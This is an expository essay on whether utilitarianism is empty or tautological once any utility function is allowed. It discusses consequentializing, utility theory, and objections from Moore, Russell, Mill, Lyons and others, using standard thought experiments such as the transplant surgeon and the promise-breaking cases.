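# Does utilitarianism become a tautology when the utility function is arbitrary?

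## The objection and the terms it uses

Utilitarianism is the moral view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative yields a greater total of welfare. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Jeremy Bentham, who published the classic version in 1789, took welfare to be pleasure minus pain. Consequentialism is the wider view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, whatever the ranking is based on. A utility function represents such a ranking by assigning higher numbers to higher-ranked outcomes.

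The philosopher Bykvist introduces utilitarianism as the claim that people should do as much good as they can by making lives go well, and remarks that on the face of it this "sounds almost trivial". Some critics think it really is trivial, at least once the utilitarian is free to decide what counts as good.

Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) has the complaint at full strength. A critic describes a judge who convicts an innocent man to avert a riot. The conviction has the best outcome and is plainly wrong, so consequentialism must be false. The consequentialist replies that the critic has assumed the wrong ranking. Count the violation of the man's rights as bad in itself, and bad enough, and convicting him no longer has the best outcome. The critic's own moral view has now become a version of consequentialism. If this reply works against every counterexample, then "an act is right if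 and only if it maximizes the good" tells us no more than "an act is right if and only if it is right". (Brown goes on to prove that it does not always work, because some moral theories match no single ranking.)

Philosophers use the term "consequentializing" for building a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same deontic verdicts as a rival theory. A deontic verdict is a judgement that an act is required, permitted or forbidden.

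The simplest way to make a utility function match a rival theory is to give the outcome of every act the theory permits the value 1 and the outcome of every act it forbids the value 0. In any situation with at least one permitted act, the highest available value is 1, and all and only the permitted acts achieve it. "Maximize value" therefore gives the same verdict as the rival theory on every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the name "Footian Procedure" for the general method of ranking the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden alternatives.

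The recipe has two problems. First, if a theory forbids every available act, all the acts score 0 and the maximizing rule permits all of them. Second, the same outcome may need both scores. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which politeness forbids a dinner guest to take the biggest slice of cake. The medium slice is permitted when a bigger one is on the plate and forbidden when only a smaller one is, so it would have to score both 1 and 0. Redescribing the options avoids this, because "medium slice, with a bigger one available" and "medium slice, with only a smaller one available" then count as different options. If every option's description includes its whole context, no option appears twice and the scores never conflict. Dietrich and List add that a ranking built this way is completely uninformative, because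 it only lists the original verdicts in another notation.

Assigning numbers to acts doesn't make a theory consequentialist, either. In *The Asymmetry Argument*, Peterson (2008) ranks Brutus's options morally, giving 0 to murdering Caesar, 1 to putting him in prison, and 2 to kindly asking him to resign, which is better than duty requires. A rule to maximize these numbers would make the request compulsory and prison forbidden, which the theory behind the ranking did not imply. Peterson cautions that the result is consequentialism only if the consequences of each act somehow determine its number.

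### Four charges

Someone who calls the principle a tautology may mean that it is true by definition, that it excludes nothing, that it gives no verdict until somebody supplies an input, or that the input is arbitrary, meaning that nobody has a reason to favour it over the alternatives. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so answering one often doesn't answer another.

Whether the principle is true by definition depends on what "the good" means. The philosopher A. C. Ewing took it to mean what people ought to bring into existence, other things being equal. On that reading, anyone who thinks it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome is misusing the word "best". But a person can deny Bentham's principle that right acts maximize pleasure without contradicting herself, and the principle may well be false.

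Brown uses an analogy from chemistry to show that even a definition like Ewing's doesn't quite produce a tautology. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for the substance that burning bodies give off. "The substance that burning bodies give off is given off by burning bodies" is false, even though it sounds trivially true, because there is no such substance. Similarly, "the thing that ought to be maximized ought to be maximized" is true only if there is exactly one such thing. It is false on any moral theory where nothing ought to be maximized, or where several things ought to be.

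The complaint about missing verdicts is correct as far as it goes. Brown quotes Peter Railton's observation that adopting consequentialism commits nobody to a particular morality until they say what the good is. The ranking is a free input, meaning that the framework uses it but does not supply it, much like forces in Newtonian mechanics. But even without a specified ranking, the framework can rule out some patterns of verdicts. Suppose we know only that a theory permits only top-ranked outcomes and that its ranking is transitive (if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z). We cannot tell from this whether to choose A or B. But if each option has the same outcome every time, the theory cannot permit only A when the choice is between A and B, only B when it is between B and C, and only C when it is between C and A, because that would require a circular ranking.

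Arbitrariness is also a separate matter, since an arbitrary input can be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a theory that lets people favour themselves up to a point. It forbids an act only if some alternative does better on two totals: the welfare of everyone except the agent, and the welfare of everyone with the agent's share multiplied by ten. Suppose I can keep a benefit worth 1 unit to me or give it up so that strangers gain 11. Giving it up does better on both totals (11 against 0, and 11 against 10), so the theory forbids me to keep it. If the strangers would gain only 9, I may keep it. The theory gives definite verdicts and rules out many acts. But it lacks a reason for using ten rather than, say, twelve, which would have reversed the verdict in the first case.

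### One function for each view, or one function for every view

The claim that consequentialism excludes nothing usually rests on the 1-and-0 construction, which proves less than it may seem to. If someone must choose between keeping a promise and breaking it, and at least one of the two is permitted, there are three possible sets of verdicts, and a utility function matches each.

| Function | Value of keeping | Value of breaking | What maximizing permits |
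|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | Keeping only |
| g | 0 | 1 | Breaking only |
| h | 1 | 1 | Either |

So for every set of verdicts, some function fits. It does not follow that any one function fits every set of verdicts, and none of these does. Someone who accepts f must say that breaking the promise is wrong, and so disagrees with anyone who accepts g or h. The same holds for more than two acts, because once the outcomes and the numbers assigned to them are fixed, exactly one set of acts ranks highest in each situation. In logical notation, ∀V ∃u (u fits V) is true and ∃u ∀V (u fits V) is false, where V ranges over sets of verdicts and u over functions.

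Peterson writes that consequentialism fits any opinion a person might hold about how to act in a given case. That is at least close to true of the whole family of consequentialist theories, but not of any single theory in it. Bentham's theory, for example, is incompatible with the view that a judge must never convict an innocent man, and Bentham can't defend his theory by pointing to another consequentialist theory that is compatible with that view.

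Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends largely on when the function is chosen. Someone who chooses f in advance can turn out to be wrong, but someone who switches from f to g whenever f gives an embarrassing answer, perhaps by stretching the definition of happiness, cannot. The charge of emptiness does apply to what the second person is doing. I think this is the most serious version of the objection, though it applies to a way of arguing and leaves each function as informative as before.

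### What is left of utilitarianism

Utilitarianism has three parts, and the freedom to choose any utility function affects some more than others. The first, consequentialism, is to judge acts by their outcomes. The second, which economists call welfarism, is to judge outcomes only by people's welfare. The third, sum-ranking, is to add that welfare up.

If any function of outcomes can serve as the utility function, consequentialism is the only part of utilitarianism that remains. Suppose someone could break a promise to a dying man that nobody else knows about without changing anyone's welfare. A function that scores breaking the promise at 0 and keeping it at 1 ranks the two outcomes differently, although welfarism has to treat them as equal. Sum-ranking is lost too, because the function no longer has to add up people's welfare, as utilitarianism requires. If two people have welfare 5 and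 5 in one outcome, and 9 and 2 in another, adding favours the unequal outcome by 11 to 10, while a function that counts only the worse-off person's welfare favours the equal one by 5 to 2.

A critic might grant all this and still require the utilitarian to add up welfare, but allow any *welfare* function for each person. Formally, the whole problem then returns. For any function u over outcomes and any fixed population of n people, we can define each person's welfare in outcome x as u(x)/n. The total is then u(x), so every function is a sum of "welfares". Only the meaning of "welfare" rules this out. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, so a utilitarian who wants to condemn the secret breach of promise this way has to maintain that it makes somebody's life go worse. People can dispute that claim, and in this case it is not easy to defend.

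### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Adding utilities also requires numbers whose sum is meaningful, and not all utility numbers meet that condition. The word "utility" causes confusion too. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, objects to using it for a person's good, arguing that "good" and "wellbeing" already have that meaning and that the extra term has led economists and philosophers into mistakes. In decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, a utility function represents what someone prefers, which may not be what is good for them.

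A person's preference ordering is complete if, for any two options, they prefer one or are indifferent. It is transitive if, whenever they like A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, they also like A at least as much as C. For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the ordering if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. Such a function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

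Ordinal numbers are no use for averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the top number from 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but changes the second average to 5, making it the higher one.

Cardinal utility also records how far apart the options are, and the standard way to measure these distances is with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is ¾. If we put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at ¾, because the lottery's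 expected utility (each prize's utility times its probability, added up) is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. If we instead put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4. The two scales are related by u′ = 4u + 1. Like Celsius and Fahrenheit, they differ only in where they put zero and how big a unit is.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved when this method works. Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting stated conditions can be described as maximizing some function. In Schwarz's presentation there are five conditions on preferences over lotteries:

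- Completeness and transitivity, as above.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other one is worse.
- Independence: replacing one prize in a lottery with a prize at least as good, and leaving everything else alone, never makes the lottery worse.
- Reduction: only the final chances of each prize matter, however many stages the lottery has.

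A person's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if she ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. Any two such functions differ only in their zero point and unit. The conditions exclude some people. A traveller who likes Cardiff best, but would take Bangkok for certain over any gamble with even the slightest risk of Amsterdam, violates continuity and so has no such function. But the conditions don't restrict which cities a person prefers, so travellers with opposite tastes can both meet them.

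### Where arbitrariness can enter

A utilitarian has to make four choices to reach a verdict from these materials, and each could be arbitrary.

One question the theorem leaves open is how to compare different people's scales. Suppose two travellers each have a utility of 1 for Cardiff and ¾ for Bangkok, and one of them can go to each city. The total is 1¾ whichever of them gets Cardiff. If the second traveller's numbers are multiplied by ten, which the theorem allows because it changes only the unit, sending the second traveller to Cardiff gives a total of 10¾, and sending the first gives 8½. Neither person's preferences have changed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one of them may regard Cardiff as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot, and their preferences could still be identical. Adding utilities across people therefore requires a way to convert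 between their scales, which their preferences don't provide.

Another question is whose ranking to use. Utilitarians use one ranking for everybody. An agent-relative ranking may differ from one agent to another, which allows many more moral views to be expressed as maximizing. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, mentions an absolute ban on lying, which a consequentializer can restate by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Your lie is then infinitely bad in your ranking, but not necessarily in mine.

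How outcomes are described also matters. Utilitarians have tended to count only what an act causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now standard to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself and the promise it breaks. As the cake example shows, the 1-and-0 construction never runs into a clash if the description includes enough context.

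Finally, a utilitarian has to say what counts as welfare. If only pleasure counts, the encyclopedia notes, we ought to lobotomize people whenever the operation would maximize pleasure by leaving them to enjoy simple bodily pleasures without intellectual discontent. If understanding the world is also part of a good life, the operation may leave patients worse off, even if they are content afterwards. The account of welfare can therefore decide whether the surgeon should operate, whereas changing the unit on one person's utility scale doesn't alter any choice that person would make.

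## Redefining happiness to escape a counterexample

A utilitarian who stretches the meaning of happiness to meet an objection seldom says so, and the move can look much like an ordinary defence. The economist Scott Sumner described a debate like this in an April 2019 post on Econlib. A critic tells him that utilitarianism would require some practice that leads to a nightmarish society. Sumner answers that the critic has considered only the direct effects, and that whatever creates a nightmarish society is almost certainly not making it happier. He adds that if hedonism leaves you with a sickness in your soul, "then it's not making you happy, is it?" The critic replies that utilitarianism, defined that broadly, is "little more than a tautology".

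Sumner predicts that people would be miserable in the society the critic describes, which might be true and could in principle be tested. The remark about the soul is ambiguous. It may mean that pleasure-seekers end up feeling wretched, which is also a claim about how people feel. But if it means that someone with a sick soul is unhappy however cheerful she feels, then no evidence of cheerfulness could count against it, and the critic has a point.

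Sumner replies to the tautology charge that utilitarianism is a guide to public policy and too blunt for daily life. That doesn't answer the charge, because if "happier" only meant "less nightmarish", advice to make society happier would be as useless to a legislature as to anyone else. The policies he names, including carbon taxes, drug legalization and more immigration, are a better defense, because an opponent can accept his standard and argue that one of them would make people less happy.

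In the comments, Sumner challenged readers to name one plausible policy that really would raise happiness and is still bad. Gene Callahan replied that people have justified every policy ever proposed on utilitarian grounds, and that the numbers are "simply made-up nonsense to justify whatever policy one already wanted to back". Sumner answered that he wanted policies that actually raise happiness, not ones whose backers merely say they do. This is a fair answer as long as the backers can be wrong about happiness. Sumner thinks they can, and believes we now know whether China's Great Leap Forward made people happier. If so, Callahan's complaint is about careless or dishonest estimates of happiness, which are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theory but don't make it empty.

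Sumner's handling of particular cases is more worrying. One commenter suggested that in a sufficiently racist society, segregation laws would maximize happiness. Sumner said this was false no matter how racist the society was, then conceded when pressed that it was possible in theory but very unlikely. Another commenter brought up the conquest of North America. Sumner granted that European settlement might have raised total happiness but denied that it had been a bad idea, and he said that the wrongs settlers did to native people had also reduced happiness. So on his account, each proposed counterexample either did not raise happiness or was not bad. We would expect this if Sumner were right, but also if he were adjusting his estimates of happiness to suit his moral opinions. His example of kidney markets is a better test, because he and his opponents could agree that such markets raise happiness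 and still disagree about whether to allow them.

### Predicting bad effects and redefining welfare

The same comment thread contains a well-known case that separates the two kinds of defence. A surgeon has one healthy patient and five others who will die without transplants. He could save the five by killing the healthy patient and using his organs. Suppose each of the six would have 40 more good years if they survived. Killing the healthy patient then yields 200 years of good life, 160 more than sparing him.

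Utilitarians usually reply that if surgeons did this, frightened people would stay away from hospitals and more of them would die. On these numbers, the reply succeeds if everybody else loses more than 160 years in total, which is an empirical claim that may be false. A commenter called KevinDC described a case where it is false. The surgeons falsify records, cover for one another and kill too rarely to arouse suspicion, so nobody ever finds out. Everybody else then loses nothing, and the killing again produces a net gain of 160 years. A utilitarian has to accept this result, as one reader of the thread did, or give up the theory.

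KevinDC complains that most utilitarians do neither and instead go back to explaining why the plot would come to light. He compares this to criticizing a controlled experiment because real life has no controls. Sumner thinks that a theory is true enough if it holds in every actual situation, and that he therefore doesn't need to account for conspiracies that never happen. That may be enough for a guide to policy, but a general theory of right action also has to cover the surgeons who act in secret.

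Now imagine a defender who says that years of life bought by murder are worth nothing to the person who lives them. The five recipients gain nothing, and the totals are 0 for killing and 40 for sparing. Secrecy makes no difference to this, and neither does how much the recipients enjoy their lives. The answer would be the same with five thousand recipients. (A defender could also count the killing as bad in itself, whatever it does to anyone's welfare, but that would abandon welfarism.)

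The redefined theory still has content, since it implies that the surgeon acts wrongly. But the defender can no longer cite its agreement with common opinion about surgeons as evidence for it, because she chose the definition of welfare to guarantee that agreement.

### Mill's higher pleasures

Nineteenth-century critics called utilitarianism a doctrine fit for swine, and John Stuart Mill answered them by revising the account of pleasure. In *Utilitarianism*, he defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. He granted that much more needed to be said about what pleasure and pain include, and about how far the theory leaves this "an open question", but he thought these explanations would not affect the theory of life on which utilitarianism rests.

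Redefining happiness can change utilitarianism's verdicts. In *Utilitarianism*, Ewing (1948) imagines a choice between thirty more years with the pleasures of a pig and twenty-nine with the pleasures of a reasonably cultivated human being, every year equally pleasant. If only the quantity of pleasure counts, the thirty years are better. Ewing thinks it would be rational and right to choose the twenty-nine. Mill could agree, because he held that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others. If a year of the human pleasures is worth 4 per cent more than a year of the pig's, the twenty-nine human years are worth as much as 30.16 of the pig's, which is more than the thirty on offer.

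Whether this was an evasion depends on how Mill decided which pleasures are higher. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, describes the test as whether all or almost all people who are well acquainted with two pleasures decidedly prefer one of them. A utilitarian can state this test without knowing which pleasures it will favour. If almost everyone who knew both poetry and card games well decidedly preferred cards, Mill would have to rank cards higher.

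Mill knew that people often abandon the higher pleasures, and he explained that they had lost the capacity to enjoy them. He doubted that anyone still equally open to both kinds of pleasure had ever calmly preferred the lower. If there is separate evidence that a former poetry reader can no longer enjoy poems, it is reasonable to exclude her judgment. But if the only evidence is that she now plays cards instead, the same reasoning excludes everyone who chooses cards, and no one's choice can count against poetry.

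### Moore's definition of "right"

In 1903, G. E. Moore produced a tautology by redefining "right" instead of happiness. He wrote in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that "right" "does and can mean nothing but 'cause of a good result'". More precisely, he defined a duty as the action that will cause more good than any possible alternative, and a permissible action as one that will not cause less.

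Moore called this "demonstrably certain" and offered a proof. He argued that to call an action a duty is to say that it is unique in value. It can't be the only valuable thing in the world, or the best thing, because then every other duty would be too. So it can be unique only in that the whole world will be better if someone performs it than if they do anything else. The weak premise is that duty is a matter of unique value. As W. D. Ross said in his Gifford lecture *The Nature of Rightness and Obligation*, the plain man who calls it right to fulfil promises is not necessarily thinking of their total consequences.

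Under Moore's definition, someone who says we must do justice though the heavens fall is asserting that the universe gains more from the justice than it loses by the falling of the heavens. She can be wrong about the gains and losses, but she has no way to say that justice comes first even when the losses are greater. Later, in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, Moore accepted the further consequence that the common distinction between duty and expediency "disappears".

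Bertrand Russell admired most of the book, but in *The Meaning of Good*, Russell (1904) called Moore's account of what we ought to do "not a definition, but a significant proposition, and in fact a false one". To show that it isn't a definition, he used Moore's own best-known argument. Moore had argued that "good" can't mean "pleasant", because "pleasure is good" is more informative than "pleasure is pleasure". Russell imagined proving to someone that an action would have the best results, and that person asking why he should do it. The answer "because you ought to do what will have the best results" adds information, which it couldn't do if "what you ought to do" just meant "what will have the best results".

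Russell thought the proposition false because some people might, to the world's advantage, "have been strangled in infancy", yet we can't blame the women who brought them up. He concluded that what we ought to do depends on the results we have reason to expect. A defender of Moore could reply that the women acted wrongly without being blameworthy, a distinction Ewing himself draws. But the dispute makes sense only if the principle could be false, and Moore's definition had ruled that out.

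Russell soon persuaded Moore to stop defining "duty" as whatever has the best possible consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005). In *Ethics* (1912), Moore held that "duty" and "expediency" differ in meaning. If they didn't, he argued, it would be "a mere tautology" to say that our duty is always to do what has the best possible consequences (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Moral Philosophy*). He still believed that the two words apply to exactly the same actions, but he now defended this as self-evident.

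Sumner ended up in a similar position. KevinDC had objected that if "good" just means "boosts happiness", then asking for a bad policy that boosts happiness is like asking for a circle with corners. Sumner answered that the two terms might well differ in meaning, but that he thought the wise policies were the same ones that boost happiness.

### Lyons on the missing theory

Giving up Moore's definition leaves open what makes one result better than another. Lyons, in *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism*, starts from the claim that utilitarians can settle moral disputes by looking at the facts. He replies that we can't use ordinary empirical methods to determine which consequences have value or, even if we assume that only welfare matters, what welfare consists of. Until someone makes a value judgement, Lyons writes, "we do not have a theory that is available for application".

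This is only his opening objection, and his main argument assumes that somebody has answered it. Even with welfare settled, he argues, the idea that morality is about promoting welfare may not pick out a single principle of right action. The most familiar candidate is act utilitarianism, which tells each person to maximize welfare with each act. Lyons imagines two singers, Alice and Barbara, who sound best when Alice sings high and Barbara low, and less good the other way round. Suppose the first arrangement is worth 10, the second is worth 6, and singing the same part is worth 2. If Alice is singing low and Barbara high, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so both obey act utilitarianism perfectly while producing 6 instead of 10.

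Another difficulty is that welfare might be greater if people had honest characters and sometimes broke the act-utilitarian rule than if they always kept it. An honest person will sometimes tell a truth that does slightly more harm than good, but people who trust her can cooperate in ways that make up for it. Lyons concludes that the best principle may have to combine acts, rules and dispositions, and that nobody knows how to weigh them. It is also unclear whether to compare principles by supposing that everyone follows the same one or that different people follow different ones, and whether to require perfect obedience or only sincere acceptance.

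These difficulties make utilitarianism indeterminate rather than tautological, since each candidate principle forbids something. But the indeterminacy lets a defender switch principles to avoid a counterexample. Suppose that during a shortage I could secretly take more than my ration without harming the rationing scheme. Act utilitarianism may require me to take it, and most people would call that free-riding. A utilitarian could switch to a version that condemns free-riding, but Lyons warns that if her only reason is that free-riding seems wrong, her theory is "driven by external factors rather than by its own guiding utilitarian idea".

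### Three accounts of welfare

Utilitarians can reply to the opening objection by saying what welfare is. Hedonists, like Bentham, count only pleasure and pain. On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. On objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

Ewing describes a witch doctor who roasts images of his enemies over a slow fire and takes great pleasure in the agony he wrongly believes they feel. Suppose we add a visitor who could tell him the truth. This would end his pleasure and affect nobody else, and all he wants in the matter is for his enemies to suffer.

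Hedonistic utilitarianism implies that the visitor ought to keep quiet, since the truth would only destroy pleasure. A simple desire theory permits either choice, because the enemies are unharmed and the witch doctor's desire goes unfulfilled whether or not he learns of it. If the list of goods includes knowledge but not pleasure, the visitor ought to tell the witch doctor the truth. So each account specifies what goes into the utility function, and the three give different verdicts.

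Broad labels for theories of welfare determine much less. Many objective lists include both pleasure and knowledge, so the verdict depends on how much each counts. A desire theorist who counts only the desires people would have if they knew all the facts must first work out what a fully informed witch doctor would want. "Welfare is whatever is on the objective list" is no more informative than "welfare is whatever is good for you" until someone specifies what is on the list.

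Ewing uses the witch doctor as an argument against hedonism. He compares a man enjoying the company of friends with a man getting equal pleasure from torturing enemies, and says that the second man's state of mind is much less desirable, even if the torture is imaginary. Hedonists about welfare could answer that a state of mind can be ugly and still be good for the person in it. But they can't say that cruel pleasure isn't really pleasure unless they had a reason to think so before Ewing brought up the case.

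### Principled and ad hoc accounts

To tell whether an account of welfare is principled or ad hoc, it helps to ask whether its defender specified it before working out the verdict and whether she also has to use it in other cases.

The rule that years of life gained by killing are worth nothing has two problems. Its defender adopted it because of the case of the surgeon who kills for organs, and it gives implausible results in other cases. When police shoot a gunman to save ten hostages, for example, it implies that the hostages' remaining years are worthless to them. She could accept this, and would then have a strange but general theory. If she narrows the rule to surgeons who kill for organs, it is useful only in the case she designed it for.

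By contrast, someone may have already said, about the witch doctor, that being deceived makes a life go worse. The secret surgeons deceive a whole town about its hospital. The killing gains 160 years, or 58,400 days. If the deception takes the equivalent of one good day from each resident, then on her account the killing is right in a town of 50,000 people and wrong in a town of 60,000. Few critics will like that answer, but nobody could accuse her of choosing the account to please them. She must also count the same kind of loss when a doctor tells a dying patient a comforting lie.

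An account of happiness need not be settled before it is tested against cases. Mill changed his account of pleasure in response to critics, and philosophers routinely revise principles and judgements in the light of each other. But they should keep the revised account when the next case counts against it. Likewise, an economist who chooses welfare weights to make an existing tax system optimal should keep those weights when they count against the next policy.

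An account can pass both tests and still be false. Hedonism passes them, since Bentham specified it long before Ewing thought of the witch doctor and it applies wherever anyone feels pleasure or pain, but Ewing still did not find it credible.

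## Rewriting a ban on promise-breaking as maximization

Consequentialists who think things other than welfare matter can answer counterexamples more easily. They can count a broken promise as bad in itself, without changing their account of happiness. If every moral view could be reproduced this way, the rule "bring about the highest-ranked outcome" would exclude none of them.

In a test case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe has made a promise, and breaking it would prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise of their own. Suppose the three promises are equally serious and nobody's welfare depends on what Abe does. Most people would say Abe must keep his promise. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore calls a rule like this an "agent-centered restriction". It forbids a type of act even when committing it would prevent two or more other people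 from doing the same thing.

### Dreier's recipe

Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, described a simple way to restate a rule such as a ban on promise-breaking in consequentialist terms. We take whatever features of an act the rule treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". Here the relevant feature is that the act breaks a promise.

It may sound odd to call the breaking of a promise a consequence of breaking it. In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann explains the idea using Dreier's later distinction between causal and constitutive consequences. If Abe breaks his promise, his friend's disappointment is a causal consequence. The fact that Abe has broken a promise is a constitutive consequence, because it is part of how the world will be if he breaks it.

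If each broken promise counts as −10, the total is −20 when Abe keeps his promise, because Bert and Carl then break theirs, and −10 when Abe breaks his. Maximizing requires Abe to break his promise, which is the wrong verdict. A larger penalty doesn't help, because at −1,000 each the totals are −2,000 and −1,000. The recipe has so far given everyone the goal of minimizing broken promises, but the original rule forbids Abe to break a promise even for that purpose.

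We could try making Abe's promise more important than the others. If breaking it counts as −30 and breaking each of the other two still counts as −10, keeping it gives −20 and breaking it gives −30, so Abe must keep it. But the rule also applies to Bert. Suppose that on another day Bert could stop Abe from breaking his promise by breaking his own. Breaking it gives −10 and keeping it gives −30, so Bert must break his promise, which the rule forbids. As Baumann points out, to get both verdicts right we would have to count Abe's promise as more important than Bert's and Bert's as more important than Abe's.

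The solution is an agent-relative ranking, in which each person's own broken promises count as −30 and everybody else's as −10.

| | Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking for everybody | −20 | −10 |
| Abe's ranking | −20 | −30 |
| Bert's ranking | −40 | −10 |

Abe now has to keep his promise, because he must choose the outcome that is highest in his own ranking. The other outcome is higher in Bert's ranking, but that ranking applies only to Bert's choices. When Bert could break a promise to stop Abe, breaking it scores −30 in Bert's ranking and keeping it scores −10, so he must keep his promise too.

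An outcome that is higher in Abe's ranking need not be better for Abe, since he may gain nothing by keeping his promise. The encyclopedia's explanation is that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, which gives him a reason, which a bystander lacks, to prefer keeping them.

### Making the ban absolute

Abe's ranking puts keeping his promise first when breaking it would prevent two other people from breaking theirs, but not when it would prevent four. With four, keeping his promise gives −40 and breaking it gives −30. Enough broken promises by others will outweigh any finite penalty for breaking his own, as long as each subtracts the same amount. That may be acceptable to someone who thinks Abe should break his promise when enough is at stake, but an absolute ban requires something stronger.

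One could give Abe's own broken promises infinite disvalue, so that no number of other people's broken promises could outweigh one of his. But then, if he has to break either one or two of his promises, both options have a utility of minus infinity, and he can maximize utility by breaking two. Any chance of a breach also brings an option's expected utility down to minus infinity, so if all his options carry some risk, they all come out equal.

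Dreier suggested lexically prior weight, which avoids the problem with counting. We describe each outcome by a pair of numbers, with Abe's broken promises first and other people's second. We then rank the pairs as in alphabetical order, comparing the second numbers only when the first are equal. Then (0, 1,000,000) ranks above (1, 0), as an absolute ban requires, and (1, 0) ranks above (2, 0).

The lexical ranking violates the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem because even a tiny risk of breaking the promise outweighs any lesser benefit. The preferences of the traveller who won't accept the slightest risk of Amsterdam violate it in the same way. Peterson notes that mathematicians have developed utility theories that represent such preferences with a list of numbers instead of a single number.

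Now suppose Abe can avoid breaking two promises next week by breaking one today. The pairs are (1, 0) and (2, 0), so under this ranking he ought to break one today. Baumann notes that non-consequentialist theories typically forbid this too. To match them, the ranking has to be relative to times as well as people, so that avoiding a broken promise now always ranks above avoiding broken promises later.

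In the comments on the LessWrong post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, one commenter objected that an agent who follows an absolute rule against lying would need a different ranking at almost every moment. Another suggested a single function that assigns minus infinity to every history in which the agent ever lies. That would work for an agent who can be sure of never lying. But if the only way to avoid two lies next week is to lie today, both histories score minus infinity, so the function permits today's lie, which the rule forbids.

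### The Footian Procedure

Dreier's recipe starts from the features that a theory treats as morally relevant, and it can take several attempts to weight them correctly. The Footian Procedure instead starts from the theory's verdicts and ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives. If some permissible acts are morally better than others according to the theory, the procedure ranks their outcomes higher by the same degree. For Abe, we rank the outcome of keeping the promise highest and don't need to ask why it belongs there.

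The procedure fails if a theory's "morally better" relation forms a cycle. Imagine a theory on which one act is morally better than another if it does better on at least two of fidelity, kindness and honesty. Suppose three acts rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on fidelity; C, A, B on kindness; and B, C, A on honesty. Then A is morally better than B (on fidelity and kindness), B is better than C (on fidelity and honesty), and C is better than A (on kindness and honesty). A utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) can't be greater than itself.

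Where the Footian Procedure works, its success isn't evidence for consequentialism, since it would have worked equally well for the opposite verdicts. The encyclopedia contrasts it with a Coherentist Procedure, in which we also consult our judgments about what people ought to prefer. Those judgments can conflict with the moral verdicts. Suppose a theory implies that turning my daughter in to the police is morally better than not turning her in, but it seems that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. The Footian Procedure still ranks the outcome in which I turn her in higher. Under the Coherentist Procedure, I have to revise either the moral verdict or my judgment about preference, so fitting the verdict isn't enough to justify a ranking.

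### Peterson's theorem

Peterson (2010), in *A Royal Road to Consequentialism?*, set out to show that all moral theories can be consequentialized. His 2008 conference paper contains a proof meant to yield cardinal utilities, because calculating expected utility requires more than a ranking. Oddie and Milne had already proved a theorem of this kind in 1991, but they assumed that a real number can represent the value of every consequence. Peterson objects that many non-consequentialists would reject this assumption because they think some consequences are incomparable and others infinitely bad.

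Peterson's own proof uses probabilities. Suppose that, under your moral theory, breaking a promise is always wrong, and you are 99 per cent sure that you promised a librarian to return a book today. Then the probability is 0.99 that returning the book has the highest moral status among your options, and 0.01 that keeping it does. He assumes that there is always at least a little doubt of this kind about real acts, even if the theory leaves no doubt about acts in thought experiments.

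His other main assumption is an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for ordinary choices. Suppose a diner is choosing from two red and two white wines. She is equally likely to want red or white, and equally likely to pick either wine of each colour. The chance that she picks a particular red is ½ × ½ = ¼, whether she decides on the colour first or chooses directly from all four. In general, if A is a subset of B and contains x,

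p(x is chosen from B) = p(x is chosen from A) × p(the choice from B is in A).

Peterson replaces "is chosen" with "has the highest moral status". If the probabilities satisfy this axiom and the usual laws of probability, there is a positive utility function u such that the probability of x being the best act in any set is u(x) divided by the sum of the utilities in that set. The function is unique except for the choice of unit. The proof defines u(x) as the probability that x is the best of all the available acts, and the formula then follows from the axiom. For the library book, the utilities are 0.99 and 0.01, or equivalently 99 and 1.

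These numbers measure how likely an act is to be the best one, not how good it is. If you were only 60 per cent sure that you had made the promise, the ratio would fall from 99:1 to 3:2, although your moral theory, including its ban on breaking promises, would not have changed.

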